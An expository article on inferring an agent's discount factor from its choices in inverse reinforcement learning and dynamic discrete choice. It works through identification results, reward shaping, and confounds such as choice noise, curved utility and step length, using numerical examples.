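# Inferring how far ahead an agent looks: discount factors in reward learning

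## Rewards, discounting and inference from behaviour

A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count in an agent's choices. Its usual symbol is γ, though economists often write β. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its full value. Behaviour is called myopic if it gives later rewards little or no weight, and farsighted if it gives them a lot. Both terms describe the behaviour, whatever its cause.

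Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have all tried to infer an agent's discount factor from its choices. They usually have to infer what the agent wants at the same time, and the two are hard to separate even in a problem with a single decision.

### A fork in the path

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives a small example. An agent at a fork can go left and collect a reward of 10 immediately, or go right and collect nothing until it receives 200 four steps later.

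The fork is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with five ingredients. It has states (the positions along the two branches), actions (left or right), transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s,a), and a discount factor. Nothing is random at this fork, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. A policy, π(a|s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy is the one with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards:

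r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Going left is worth 10 whatever γ is, and going right is worth 200γ⁴. At γ = 0.4 the jackpot is worth only 5.12 from the fork, so the agent goes left. At γ = 0.5 it is worth 12.5, so the agent goes right. The branches tie when γ⁴ = 0.05, or γ is about 0.47. (Samiei and colleagues put the switch at 0.5, but their table already gives the right branch a higher value there.) One choice therefore gives an observer a bound on γ. If the agent goes right, its γ is above about 0.47, provided the observer has the rewards correct.

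In the same paper's hazard fork example, both very myopic and very farsighted agents take the 10, so that choice does not establish that an agent is impatient. Left again gives a reward of 10, while right gives 0, then 50, then −50, for a discounted total of 50γ − 50γ². A very myopic agent goes left because the 50 is too far off to matter, and a very farsighted agent does so because it gives the later loss nearly as much weight as the gain. Only agents with γ between about 0.28 and 0.72 go right. An observer who knows every reward exactly and sees the agent go left can therefore narrow γ only to two separate ranges, one at each end of the scale.

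### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

Researchers often convert γ into a number of steps with the formula 1/(1−γ). This is the sum of the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, so for an agent with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth the same as a single reward of 10 now.

As a horizon it is only rough, because the weights fade and never stop. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) has a stricter definition. Pick a tolerance η; the effective horizon is then the smallest number of steps H such that the rewards beyond H carry at most a share η of the total weight. That share works out at γᴴ, which makes the comparison easy:

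| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Share of weight beyond that many steps | Steps that cover 95% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 29 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 299 |

An agent with a "ten-step horizon" thus places over a third of its weight on rewards beyond the tenth step. The horizon, 1/(1−γ), also grows much faster as γ approaches 1. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a step, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds fifty, so a small error in estimating γ near 1 produces a large error in the estimated horizon.

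### The Bellman equation and its soft version

Adding up whole futures becomes unmanageable once a problem has many decisions in it. The Bellman equation replaces the long sum with a relation between neighbouring states:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′), where V(s) is the largest Q(s,a) over all actions a

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a now and choosing well afterwards. The sum over next states s′ is the continuation value, the expected discounted reward from the next state onward. If we work back from the end with γ = 0.5, the jackpot is worth 200 on arrival, 100 one step earlier, then 50, then 25, and 12.5 at the fork.

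An agent that follows this equation exactly makes the same choice every time it meets the same state (ties aside). Real data do not look like that. As Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, different people in the same recorded state typically make different choices, and the strict model cannot explain it. The usual remedy is a soft version, in which the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q/σ):

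π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ)

The best-action value changes accordingly, from the maximum to V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ). The choice noise σ sets how much a difference in value affects behaviour. At the jackpot fork with γ = 0.5, the right branch is worth 2.5 more, so the agent goes right 92% of the time with σ = 1 but only 56% of the time with σ = 10. The rule approaches strict maximisation as σ shrinks towards 0, and choosing uniformly at random as σ grows.

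### Two fields, one formula

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Dynamic discrete choice is its older counterpart in econometrics. Both use the soft choice rule but start from different assumptions about why choices look random.

In dynamic discrete choice, each action carries an extra payoff, called a shock, that the agent sees and the observer does not. For example, a driver may take the slow road on Tuesday because of an errand that no dataset records. The agent adds the shocks to the Q-values and picks the action with the highest total, so its choice is random only from the observer's side. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale σ, the observer should expect exactly the choice probabilities given by the soft rule.

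The standard derivation in IRL uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities. The agent maximises the discounted sum of rewards plus σ times the entropy of its policy at each step. This entropy bonus makes the best policy a mixture of actions, with probabilities given by the same formula.

Rawat and Rust show that the two models have the same choice probabilities and Bellman equations, and that the entropy bonus equals the average payoff from the shocks the observer doesn't see. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) also treats them as one structural model. The interpretations still differ, and Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why people would care about the entropy of their own choices. The equivalence also doesn't cover all of IRL. An early Bayesian version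 puts ordinary Q-values, from the strict Bellman equation, into the soft rule, which amounts to treating the randomness as the agent's mistakes. Where the equivalence holds, proofs in one field about what choices can reveal, including proofs about γ, also apply in the other.

### The inverse problem

Computing a good policy from a known reward function and a known γ is the forward problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts engineers, who typically take the objective as given and ask how to compute and deploy a policy for it, with structural economists, who put most of their effort into inferring the objective from data. IRL is machine learning's version of the economists' problem. Ng and Russell first set it out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP.

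An observer with a very long record of states and actions can estimate the policy (how often each action follows each state) and the transition probabilities by counting. The record does not contain the rewards or γ. Most work in IRL simplifies the problem by assuming a value for γ. Van der Laan and colleagues also do this, arguing that inferring γ from choices requires additional assumptions or sources of information. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) instead treat both the reward function and γ as unknown and try to infer them together.

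In the jackpot fork, an observer who does not know that the jackpot is worth 200 cannot tell whether an agent that goes left discounts the jackpot heavily or places little value on it. If the jackpot is worth R to the agent, the choice shows only that Rγ⁴ is no more than 10. This is true both for R = 200 with γ = 0.4 and for R = 5 with γ = 1, where the agent does not discount at all.

The mistake is harmless as long as nothing changes. But if the jackpot moves one step closer, its value to the impatient agent rises from 5.12 to 12.8 and that agent turns right, while the patient agent still values it at 5 and turns left. To predict an agent's behaviour in a new situation, or to help it get what it wants, we have to know which of the two it is.

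Steinhardt and Evans give a human example in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last possible day. A fully rational agent in her position would do the task on the first day or never. Steinhardt and Evans ran two inference models on the same choices. One assumed that Alice chooses optimally apart from random noise, and after six days of waiting it assigned a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. The other allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's weight falls with delay, steeply at first and then more slowly, and it never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

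Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can predict each day's smoking very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values. The paper also adds false beliefs to the list of rival explanations. For example, a person who walks to a closed restaurant may not know that it is closed.

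### Three meanings of "horizon"

The word *horizon* causes trouble in this literature because researchers use it for at least three different things.

The discount factor γ can express a preference over time. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, list impatience, interest and the risk that everything stops as reasons for it. A discount factor of γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ per step, or about 11% at γ = 0.9. If the process has a probability of 1−γ of ending at each step, whatever the agent does, the agent's expected undiscounted total exactly equals the discounted sum. Fedus and colleagues adopt this reading in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), where γ is the chance per step that the episode continues. An apparent preference for early rewards may therefore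 reflect a belief about survival, and if the risk is constant, both lead to the same choices.

Horizon can also mean planning depth, the number of future steps that an agent explicitly considers before it acts. At the jackpot fork, an agent that does not discount but looks only three steps ahead finds nothing on the right-hand branch, so it takes the 10. Raising the jackpot to 20,000 would not change its choice, whereas an agent with γ = 0.4 would value that jackpot at 512 and turn right.

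In engineering, a horizon is often just a setting that someone picks because the algorithm learns better with it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that γ should ideally come from the task, but that on complicated tasks neural networks generally learn more stably with γ below 1, even when the objective includes no discounting. Samiei and colleagues found that a γ below 1 also worked better for a much simpler learner. Their program had to collect 40 rewards of equal worth from two clusters on a grid, and it was scored mainly on the undiscounted total. The best setting was γ = 0.938 with tight clusters, a horizon of about 16 steps, and 0.969 with scattered ones, about 32 steps. Setting γ = 1, which matches the score exactly, was not the best in either case. The goal never changed, so the best γ here reflects the layout of the grid and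 the learning method.

*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) notes that a lower γ can act as a regulariser, which keeps a program from fitting accidents in its data, but that lowering γ is not feasible when the task is long and rewards are sparse. The term "effective horizon" also has different meanings in different papers. Samiei and colleagues use it for 1/(1−γ), while Xu and colleagues use it for the γ or horizon that the learner adopts, which may differ from the one behind the expert's behaviour.

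Researchers disagree about how well an observer can separate an agent's rewards from its discount factor, γ. On the most pessimistic view, choices alone cannot reveal γ, because different discount factors can fit the same behaviour perfectly if the rewards are adjusted to match. Some econometricians reply that γ can be recovered when something changes the agent's future prospects but not its current reward. Others compare agents that have the same reward but different discount factors. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that, in the entropy model, observing behaviour under two known discount factors can determine the shared reward up to a constant. Xu and colleagues have the learner tune γ, whether or not it matches the expert's own. Some researchers attribute short-sighted behaviour to limited planning, and others doubt that a single γ describes people at all. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse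 Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), Skalse and Abate study agents that a single γ does not describe, and find that IRL generally cannot learn enough about their rewards to identify the correct optimal policy.

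## The case that choices alone cannot reveal the discount factor

Any discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1 can explain an agent's choices perfectly if the observer is free to choose the rewards that go with it. This is true even when the record of choices is so long that sampling error no longer matters.

Economists have known this for decades. Manski pointed out in 1993 that for any model of a forward-looking agent, there is a static model, with γ = 0, that predicts the same choices. Rust stated a general result as Lemma 3.3 of a 1994 handbook chapter and proved it for agents whose choices involve no random shocks. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, then proved it for noisy choices. According to their Proposition 2, an analyst has to supply three things before the data can determine the rewards: γ, the distribution of the shocks,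 and the agent's present and future payoffs from one reference action. Whatever the analyst supplies, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions will fit the data.

Econometricians use the term *identified set* for all the parameter values that fit perfect data equally well. Without further assumptions, the identified set for γ is its entire range, and more data of the same kind will not shrink it.

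### A proof by construction

The proof is short enough to give in full for the soft choice rule. Take any policy π that gives every action some chance, any γ below 1, and any function V that assigns a number to each state. Now give the agent this reward:

r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

Here E[V(s′)] is the average of V over the states that action a may lead to. An agent with this reward and γ follows π exactly. One can check this by using Q(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) as the agent's action values.

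1. The value of a state under the soft rule is σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ). Putting in the trial Q gives V(s) + σ log Σ π(a|s). The probabilities sum to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so this is just V(s). The arbitrary V has turned out to be the agent's value function.
2. The Bellman equation requires Q(s,a) to equal r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]. Adding γ E[V(s′)] to the reward above cancels its last term and leaves σ log π(a|s) + V(s), as required.
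3. The soft rule makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/σ), which is π(a|s) times a factor that is the same for every action in the state. The agent therefore chooses according to π.

The soft Bellman equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so this agent has no other set of action values.

Setting γ = 0 and V = 0 gives Manski's static twin, whose reward is σ log π(a|s). The twin cares only about the present but behaves exactly like the agent in the data, however much that agent planned. Rawat and Rust call σ log π(a|s) a trivial estimator of the reward. It fits perfectly, but it mixes the true reward with the agent's expectations about the future.

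The same reward also works at every other γ, because the term containing γ disappears when V = 0. Every state is worth the same to this agent, so the weight it gives the future doesn't affect its choices.

### Three accounts of one choice

Suppose that σ = 1 and an agent can either take a reward now or wait one step for a different one. It waits with probability 0.731. The odds are 0.731 to 0.269, and their logarithm is 1, so waiting must be worth 1 more to the agent than taking the reward. That is all the choice probability reveals. At least three accounts fit:

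| Account | γ | Value of taking now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent likes waiting for its own sake | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A patient agent expects a slightly larger reward | 0.9 | 8 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| An impatient agent expects a much larger reward | 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 × 18 = 9 |

The explanation with γ = 0 can be realistic, because people do have direct reasons to wait. Someone might leave money in a savings account because logging in to move it is a nuisance, which can look like patience to an observer.

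Watching the agent make this choice a million times would only give the observer more decimal places of 0.731.

### Knowing the reward for one action

Econometricians often assume that they know the reward for one *anchor action* in each state, and usually set it to zero. This assumption helps a great deal in inferring the rewards, but it does not help in inferring γ.

In Rust's best-known application, Harold Zurcher managed a fleet of buses and decided each period whether to run a bus as usual or replace its engine. A toy version has only two states, low and high mileage. Running a bus leaves it at high mileage next period, and replacing the engine returns it to low. Suppose the manager replaces the engine 10% of the time at low mileage and 50% of the time at high mileage, with σ = 1 and the reward for replacement set to zero in both states.

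Replacement now has the same value from either state, because it costs the same and leads to the same place. Under the soft rule, the value of a state equals the value of any action there minus the logarithm of that action's probability. A low-mileage bus is therefore worth log(0.5/0.1), or about 1.61, more than a high-mileage one. That figure holds for every γ. The reward for running the bus has to be the log odds of running it plus γ times 1.61, to make up for having a worn engine next period:

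| γ | Reward for running at low mileage | Reward for running at high mileage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 3.65 | 1.45 |

All three rows produce the same replacement rates. If γ = 0, the manager replaces half of the worn engines because running and replacing give the same reward today. If γ = 0.9, running gives 1.45 more reward today, but having a worn engine tomorrow reduces discounted future reward by the same amount.

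Counting also shows the problem. The manager's policy consists of two free numbers, one replacement rate for each state. The anchor fixes two of the four rewards, and the other two are enough to fit the replacement rates, so no data is left to determine γ. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) gives the general result for problems with no final period. Once the anchor's reward is set to zero, each γ from 0 up to 1 has exactly one set of rewards that fits the choices. Abbring and Daljord conclude that the unrestricted model has no empirical content, because no pattern of choices could contradict it.

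### Potential-based shaping

Even an observer who knows γ cannot recover the rewards completely. The ambiguity that remains has a name from another part of machine learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) wanted to know which bonuses a designer could add to a program's reward, perhaps to speed up its learning, without changing the best policy. Their answer was *potential-based shaping*. Pick any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and change the reward to

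r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

If a state has a potential of 10 and γ = 0.9, potential shaping subtracts 9 from the agent's reward on the step into that state and adds 10 on the next step. Discounted by one step, the 10 is worth 9, so the changes give the agent no reason to seek or avoid the state. Over a whole path, the discounted changes cancel out, except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent receives whatever it does.

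In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves the same thing for soft policies. Shaping raises the value of every action in a state by Φ(s), and adding the same amount to every action does not change the choice probabilities. Conversely, if two rewards give the same soft policy with the same γ and transition probabilities, they differ only by shaping, a result Kang credits to Magnac and Thesmar and to Cao and colleagues. So with γ fixed, the observer can work out the reward except for one unknown number per state, Φ(s).

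Letting γ vary makes the ambiguity larger, because the loan breaks even at only one discount factor. An agent with γ = 0.5 that pays 9 for a repayment of 10 one step later gets back only 5 in present value, so it will avoid that state. A different kind of adjustment is necessary to keep the behaviour the same. If a reward r fits at γ and V is the agent's value function, this reward fits at another discount factor γ′:

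r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + (γ − γ′) E[V(s′)]

Lowering γ leaves the agent's choices unchanged if the lost future value is added to the immediate reward. In the waiting example, the patient agent gets nothing on the step when it waits and 10 on the next. If γ is reduced from 0.9 to 0, the immediate reward for waiting becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 8 for taking the reward now. The agent still prefers waiting by 1, but now because waiting itself is rewarding. So when γ isn't fixed, the candidate explanations for the same choices include agents that ignore the future altogether.

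Shaping also explains a disagreement about anchor actions. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it does not limit the preferences that the model can represent. Rawat and Rust say it is "far from innocuous", since a wrong anchor can lead to wrong predictions when conditions change. Both claims are correct. For any γ below 1, some choice of potential makes the anchor's reward zero without affecting current behaviour. But shaping depends on where actions lead, so two rewards that are equivalent under one set of transition probabilities can produce different behaviour under another.

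### Agents that never make mistakes

Noise helps the observer because a soft policy reveals how much better one action is than another, in units of σ. If an agent always takes the best action, each choice shows only that the action was at least as good as the alternatives.

When Ng and Russell introduced IRL in 2000, they noted that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every policy is then optimal. This is true for every γ.

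The observer could rule this out by assuming that the agent strictly prefers what it does, but that does not help much. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it takes the action that the observer saw it take in that state, and 0 otherwise. The observed policy then earns the maximum reward at every step, so any departure loses 1 immediately and gains nothing later. This makes the policy strictly optimal for every γ. At the jackpot fork, for example, the agent may turn right because the turn itself is rewarding.

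Because rewards like these explain nothing, IRL researchers have looked for principled ways to exclude them. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. Ramachandran and Amir later showed, as Rawat and Rust recount, that this amounts to a Bayesian estimate with a prior that favours rewards of zero in most places. That prior may be sensible for some tasks, but the data fit the rejected rewards just as well, so only the prior favours the chosen one.

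### Fixing γ by convention

Most people who accept the theorem assume a value for γ and then estimate the rewards. Abbring and Daljord report that empirical researchers usually pick a plausible value, such as 0.95. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) also note that, until recently, most positive results in this literature were about recovering payoffs when everything else is known.

There is a reasonable case for fixing γ by convention. Given γ, the noise distribution and an anchor action, the data determine the rewards uniquely. Researchers who use the same convention can compare their results, and the same data could not show that they had chosen the wrong value. Some questions may not depend on γ. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues, among others, showing that certain predictions about new conditions are the same for every reward that fits the data.

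The reply is that fixing the discount factor by convention still assumes how patient the agent is. The patience implied by γ = 0.95 depends on the length of a period. With yearly decisions it corresponds to an interest rate of about 5% a year, but with monthly decisions it compounds to 0.54 over a year, a rate of about 85%. Abbring and Daljord object that values fixed this way often lack any economic justification, and cite earlier research in which estimated discount factors varied substantially between populations and kinds of choice.

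The assumed number also ends up in the estimated rewards. Suppose the agent that waits with probability 0.731 really has γ = 0.5 and values the later reward at 18. An analyst who knows that the immediate reward is worth 8, and who assumes γ = 0.95, will conclude that the later one is worth about 9.5. The model will fit perfectly, so the analyst gets no warning. (How much damage such errors do is a separate question.)

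The reply seems correct to me, but it leaves open what else the analyst should do. The theorem rules out learning γ from choices when the model is unrestricted. It gives no reason to prefer 0.95 to 0.5, and an analyst who needs one of them has to justify it with something other than the choices.

### Where the theorem stops

The construction works only if the observer can assign any reward to any action in any state. A single known fact about the rewards can be enough to make it fail. In the bus example, the reward for running a high-mileage bus is 1.61γ. If the company's accounts showed that running such a bus is worth 0.8 more this period than replacing its engine, in the same units, γ would have to be about 0.5.

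Analysts rarely have a fact like that, so many of them restrict the form of the reward instead, for example by making it depend on a few parameters. Komarova and colleagues showed that this can identify a single value of γ. That value depends on the formula being right and on what the analyst assumes about the shocks. Abbring and Daljord describe Norets and Tang's finding that a range of discount factors will generally fit if the analyst has a formula for the reward but is unsure of the exact distribution of the shocks. If the analyst assumes almost nothing about that distribution, the range is again everything from 0 to 1.

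Magnac and Thesmar found that knowing the agent's final date is not enough to determine the discount factor γ. An agent in the final period has no future to consider, so its choices there reveal its immediate preferences. But its tastes in earlier periods may be different, and the observer can adjust them to fit any γ. The final date helps only if the observer also assumes that tastes stay the same. Inference is harder still when the record combines two types of people and the observer can't tell who is who. The behaviour of one type can then be almost anything, within limits, even when γ and the noise distribution are known.

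Adversarial IRL, a newer algorithm, does not get around this either. It trains a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a program's, and is designed to separate the reward from the shaping potential in the process. Kang shows that, with deterministic transitions and perfect training, the score it learns is log π(a|s), which the observer could have found by counting the expert's actions in each state. Turning that score into a reward requires further restrictions, including that the reward depends only on the state. Such restrictions can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which a simulated four-legged "ant" lost the use of two legs after training. A program trained only to imitate failed completely, while one using the reward from adversarial IRL learned to crawl. But adversarial IRL takes γ as given, so this result is not evidence that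 γ can be recovered.

The theorem also assumes that the environment never changes. In the earlier example, no amount of data could separate three accounts of an agent that waits with probability 0.731. Those accounts make very different predictions if the later reward takes two steps to arrive instead of one. The agent that likes waiting for its own sake still waits 73% of the time. The patient agent now values the later reward at 8.1 instead of 9 and waits 52% of the time. The impatient agent values it at 4.5 and waits 3% of the time.

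The theorem is consistent with exclusion restrictions, which rely on changes that affect only the agent's prospects, and with comparisons between agents with the same goal, because both add information that the theorem leaves out. The observer in the waiting example also has to assume that the extra delay changed nothing else. If the second step of waiting is more tedious than the first, a patient agent may give up early and look impatient.

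## How reward scale, choice noise and state design imitate discounting

Most analysts know something about the rewards, so the theorem that choices alone cannot reveal γ does not strictly apply to them. An experimenter who offers people money, for example, knows the amounts. The estimate of γ then depends on assumptions about how noisy the choices are, how the analyst divides the world into states and time into steps, and what the agent believes. A mistake in any of these can produce a wrong γ even when the model fits the data well.

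Suppose an agent can have a reward of 4 now or 10 after five steps. Under the soft rule, the log odds of waiting are (10γ⁵ − 4)/σ. With γ = 0.9 and σ = 1, the later reward is worth 5.90 now, the log odds are 1.90, and the agent waits 87% of the time. Many quite different agents would wait equally often.

### Reward scale and choice noise

Tripling both σ and every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because the soft rule depends only on the ratio r/σ. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of models of how people choose routes and daily activities, gives this as one reason why a learned reward is not unique. This is harmless as long as the units of reward are arbitrary, but it becomes a problem for inferring γ when the analyst enters the rewards as 4 and 10 and then guesses σ.

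An agent with γ = 0.95 values the later reward at 7.74, so waiting is better by 3.74, compared with 1.90 for the agent with γ = 0.9. But if its choices are noisier, with σ at about 1.96, its log odds of waiting are also 1.90. No number of choices at this delay can then distinguish the two agents.

Choices at another delay can distinguish the two agents. If the reward of 10 takes ten steps to arrive, the log odds of waiting are −0.51 for the agent with γ = 0.9 and 1.01 for the one with γ = 0.95, so the first waits 37% of the time and the second 73%. The analyst does not need to know σ to tell them apart, only that the later reward is worth 2.5 times the immediate one.

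Another solution is to vary the later reward until the agent waits half the time. The two options then have equal value, whatever σ is. With a delay of five steps, the later reward at this point is 6.77 for γ = 0.9 and 5.17 for γ = 0.95.

Recording errors are a separate source of noise. Tran and colleagues say that a model should distinguish GPS error from randomness in behaviour. Suppose 10% of the choices by the agent with γ = 0.9 are recorded as the opposite choice. At the five-step delay, the recorded rate of waiting falls from 87% to 80%, and an analyst who assumes σ = 1 will estimate γ at 0.88. At the ten-step delay, the recorded rate rises from 37% to 40%, and the estimate is slightly above 0.90. If the estimate of γ changes with the delay, the noise model may therefore be wrong.

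### Curved utility

Comparing two delays works only if the analyst knows how much more the agent values 10 than 4. If these are amounts of money, the 10 may be worth less than 2.5 times as much to the agent as the 4, because utility is concave, meaning each extra dollar adds less than the one before.

Suppose the agent values an amount at its square root, so that 4 is worth 2 and 10 is worth 3.16. With γ at about 0.949 and σ at about 0.23, its log odds of waiting are 1.90 at five steps and −0.51 at ten. The agent with linear utility and γ = 0.9 has the same log odds. Concave utility makes the larger reward less attractive, and an analyst who assumes linear utility will mistake this for impatience.

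At a delay of fifteen steps, the agent with linear utility would wait 13% of the time and the one with square-root utility 8%, a difference that would take several hundred choices to detect reliably. When delays are spaced five steps apart, each fall in the log odds of waiting is γ⁵ times the previous one. This holds for any utility and noise level, as long as γ and σ are the same at every delay.

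Lotteries give a clearer test. Someone with linear utility will give up a certain 4 for a chance at 10 if the chance is above 40%, while someone with square-root utility will want at least 63%. In *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) applied this idea in experiments that measured Danish adults' attitudes to risk and delay together. They found that people were generally risk averse and obtained significantly lower discount rates than earlier studies had, so part of the apparent impatience had come from assuming linear utility.

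This correction assumes that the same curve describes risky choices and choices over time, which may not be true. Someone could dislike gambles without wanting to spread money evenly over time, or the reverse. Economists have since measured the curvature directly from choices between bundles of payments on two dates. They found much less curvature than in choices between lotteries, and allowing for it changed the estimated discount rates only modestly. The size of the correction is therefore still in doubt, though not its direction.

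### The shape of the noise

Converting 87% into log odds of 1.90 assumes that the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution. Without that assumption, 87% and 37% show only that waiting is more attractive with a five-step delay than with a ten-step one, which is true for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

In *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, Norets and Tang (2014) simulated a version of Rust's bus-engine problem with 90 levels of mileage. The true γ was 0.999, the reward for running a bus fell linearly with mileage, and the shocks had the standard distribution. They then looked for every value of γ that could explain the replacement rates, assuming that those rates and the way mileage builds up were known exactly. When they kept the reward linear but let the shocks have any distribution that did not depend on mileage, every γ between 0 and 1 fitted. When they required the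 shocks to stay close to the standard distribution, the range narrowed to between 0.52 and 1.

The straight line is a strong assumption about rewards, and with the standard shock distribution and a known γ it is more than enough to determine them. So when a formula like this one gives a precise γ, much of the precision comes from the assumed shocks. The inferred rewards also depend on the assumed distribution. Norets and Tang found that, even with γ known, cost parameters five times the true ones could fit if the distribution was left free. Finding the amount at which an agent waits half the time is more robust, since it only requires the shocks to favour each option equally often.

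The standard model can also go wrong when both rewards are far away. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) gives the example of someone who receives $15,000 a year and can choose between an extra $5,000 in year 5 and an extra $6,000 in year 10. A less patient person should be less likely to choose the later bonus. Under the soft rule, however, that probability falls only until γ drops to about 0.84, then rises as γ drops further. A very impatient person hardly cares about either bonus, so the probability of choosing each one is close to 50%. As a result, γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.75 give almost the same probability of choosing the later bonus, whatever σ is.

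Apesteguia and Ballester propose putting the randomness in the discount rate instead of in the values of the options. They say the problem matters little in practice for time preferences, because experiments seldom use such distant payments. Reanalysing the Danish data, they estimated a discount rate of 0.27 with the standard model and 0.26 with theirs. The estimates of risk aversion differed more, at 0.66 with the standard model and 0.75 with theirs, on a scale where square-root utility scores 0.5. This difference could still affect estimates of γ, because analysts use risk aversion to correct for the curvature of utility. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, reply that some of the criticism of standard models of risky choice went too far, and that some models in use behave properly.

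### Hidden costs and unexpected endings

Adding the same constant c to every reward does not change the agent's choices in a task that never ends, because it raises the value of every state by c/(1−γ) whatever the agent does. But if the agent's choices affect when the task ends, the constant gives the agent a reason to stay or leave. Tran and colleagues therefore call such shifts harmless only when the episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled.

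Suppose that taking the 4 ends the task and that each step of waiting gives the agent a reward of −0.82, perhaps because waiting is dull. An agent that does not discount then values waiting for the later reward at 10 − 5 × 0.82 = 5.9. It waits 87% of the time, and an analyst who leaves out the negative reward will conclude that γ = 0.9.

Changing the size of the rewards exposes the cost. If both are halved, to 2 now or 5 later, the agent with γ = 0.9 still prefers to wait and does so 72% of the time. The agent with the hidden cost now gets only 0.9 from waiting, so it waits 25% of the time. Discounting takes away a fixed share of a reward, whereas a cost per step takes away a fixed amount. (This test also assumes linear utility, since a curve could change how the agent responds to smaller amounts.)

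Some researchers use this overlap deliberately. In recursive logit, a standard model of route choice, a driver picks one road after another until reaching the destination. The model sets γ to 1 and represents the driver's wish to arrive sooner as a cost of travel time. Adding a large enough constant to the reward for every road would turn these costs into bonuses, and the best plan would then be to drive in circles forever.

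A chance that the process will end at each step has the same effect as discounting. An agent with γ = 0.99 that faces a 5% chance of this at each step behaves as if γ were 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. Its apparent horizon, 1/(1−γ), falls from 100 steps to about 17. An analyst can easily miss this risk if the data include only episodes that ran to completion, because those episodes contain no early endings.

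One way to detect the risk is to guarantee the later reward even if the process ends early. The agent in this example would then value a reward of 10 after five steps at 9.5 instead of 7.4. An agent that faces no such risk and whose true γ is 0.94 would still value it at about 7.4.

### The length of a step

As with the yearly and monthly decisions earlier, γ has to be converted when the length of a step changes. A γ of 0.99 per second is equivalent to 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, per ten seconds.

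This conversion isn't always enough, because a longer step can also merge several decisions into one. Suppose an agent decides every second whether to keep waiting, and stays with probability 0.87 each time. It then has a 25% chance of still waiting after ten seconds. An analyst who models the ten seconds as a single decision will find log odds of staying of −1.1, whereas the log odds at each of the agent's decisions were 1.9. If the analyst holds the rewards and σ fixed, the agent will look much less patient than it is.

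Activities of different lengths cause a related problem. If the five-step wait takes five hours and the analyst counts it as one step, an agent with γ = 0.9 per hour will appear to have γ = 0.59. If the wait takes ten hours, the same agent will appear to have γ = 0.35. Tran and colleagues recommend that models of daily schedules include the duration of each activity. Without durations, a model may predict the next activity correctly but misrepresent how people divide their time. If the data include time stamps, the analyst can check whether the estimated γ changes with the duration of the options.

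### Merged states and rewards in the wrong place

The state in an MDP should contain everything that matters for what happens next. To save space, an analyst might merge the five steps of waiting into a single "waiting" state, with a one-in-five chance of the reward arriving at each step. The average delay is still five steps, but the model now includes some very short waits.

An agent that discounts gains more value from the short waits than it loses from the long ones. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 with this random delay is worth 6.43, compared with 5.90 for a fixed delay of five steps. To match the agent's actual choices, the analyst has to lower γ to 0.88. If a ten-step wait is merged in the same way, the analyst has to lower γ to 0.84.

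Time already spent waiting predicts the agent's behaviour, which is a sign of the problem. An agent with one step to go is far less likely to give up than one with four, but the merged model treats them as the same.

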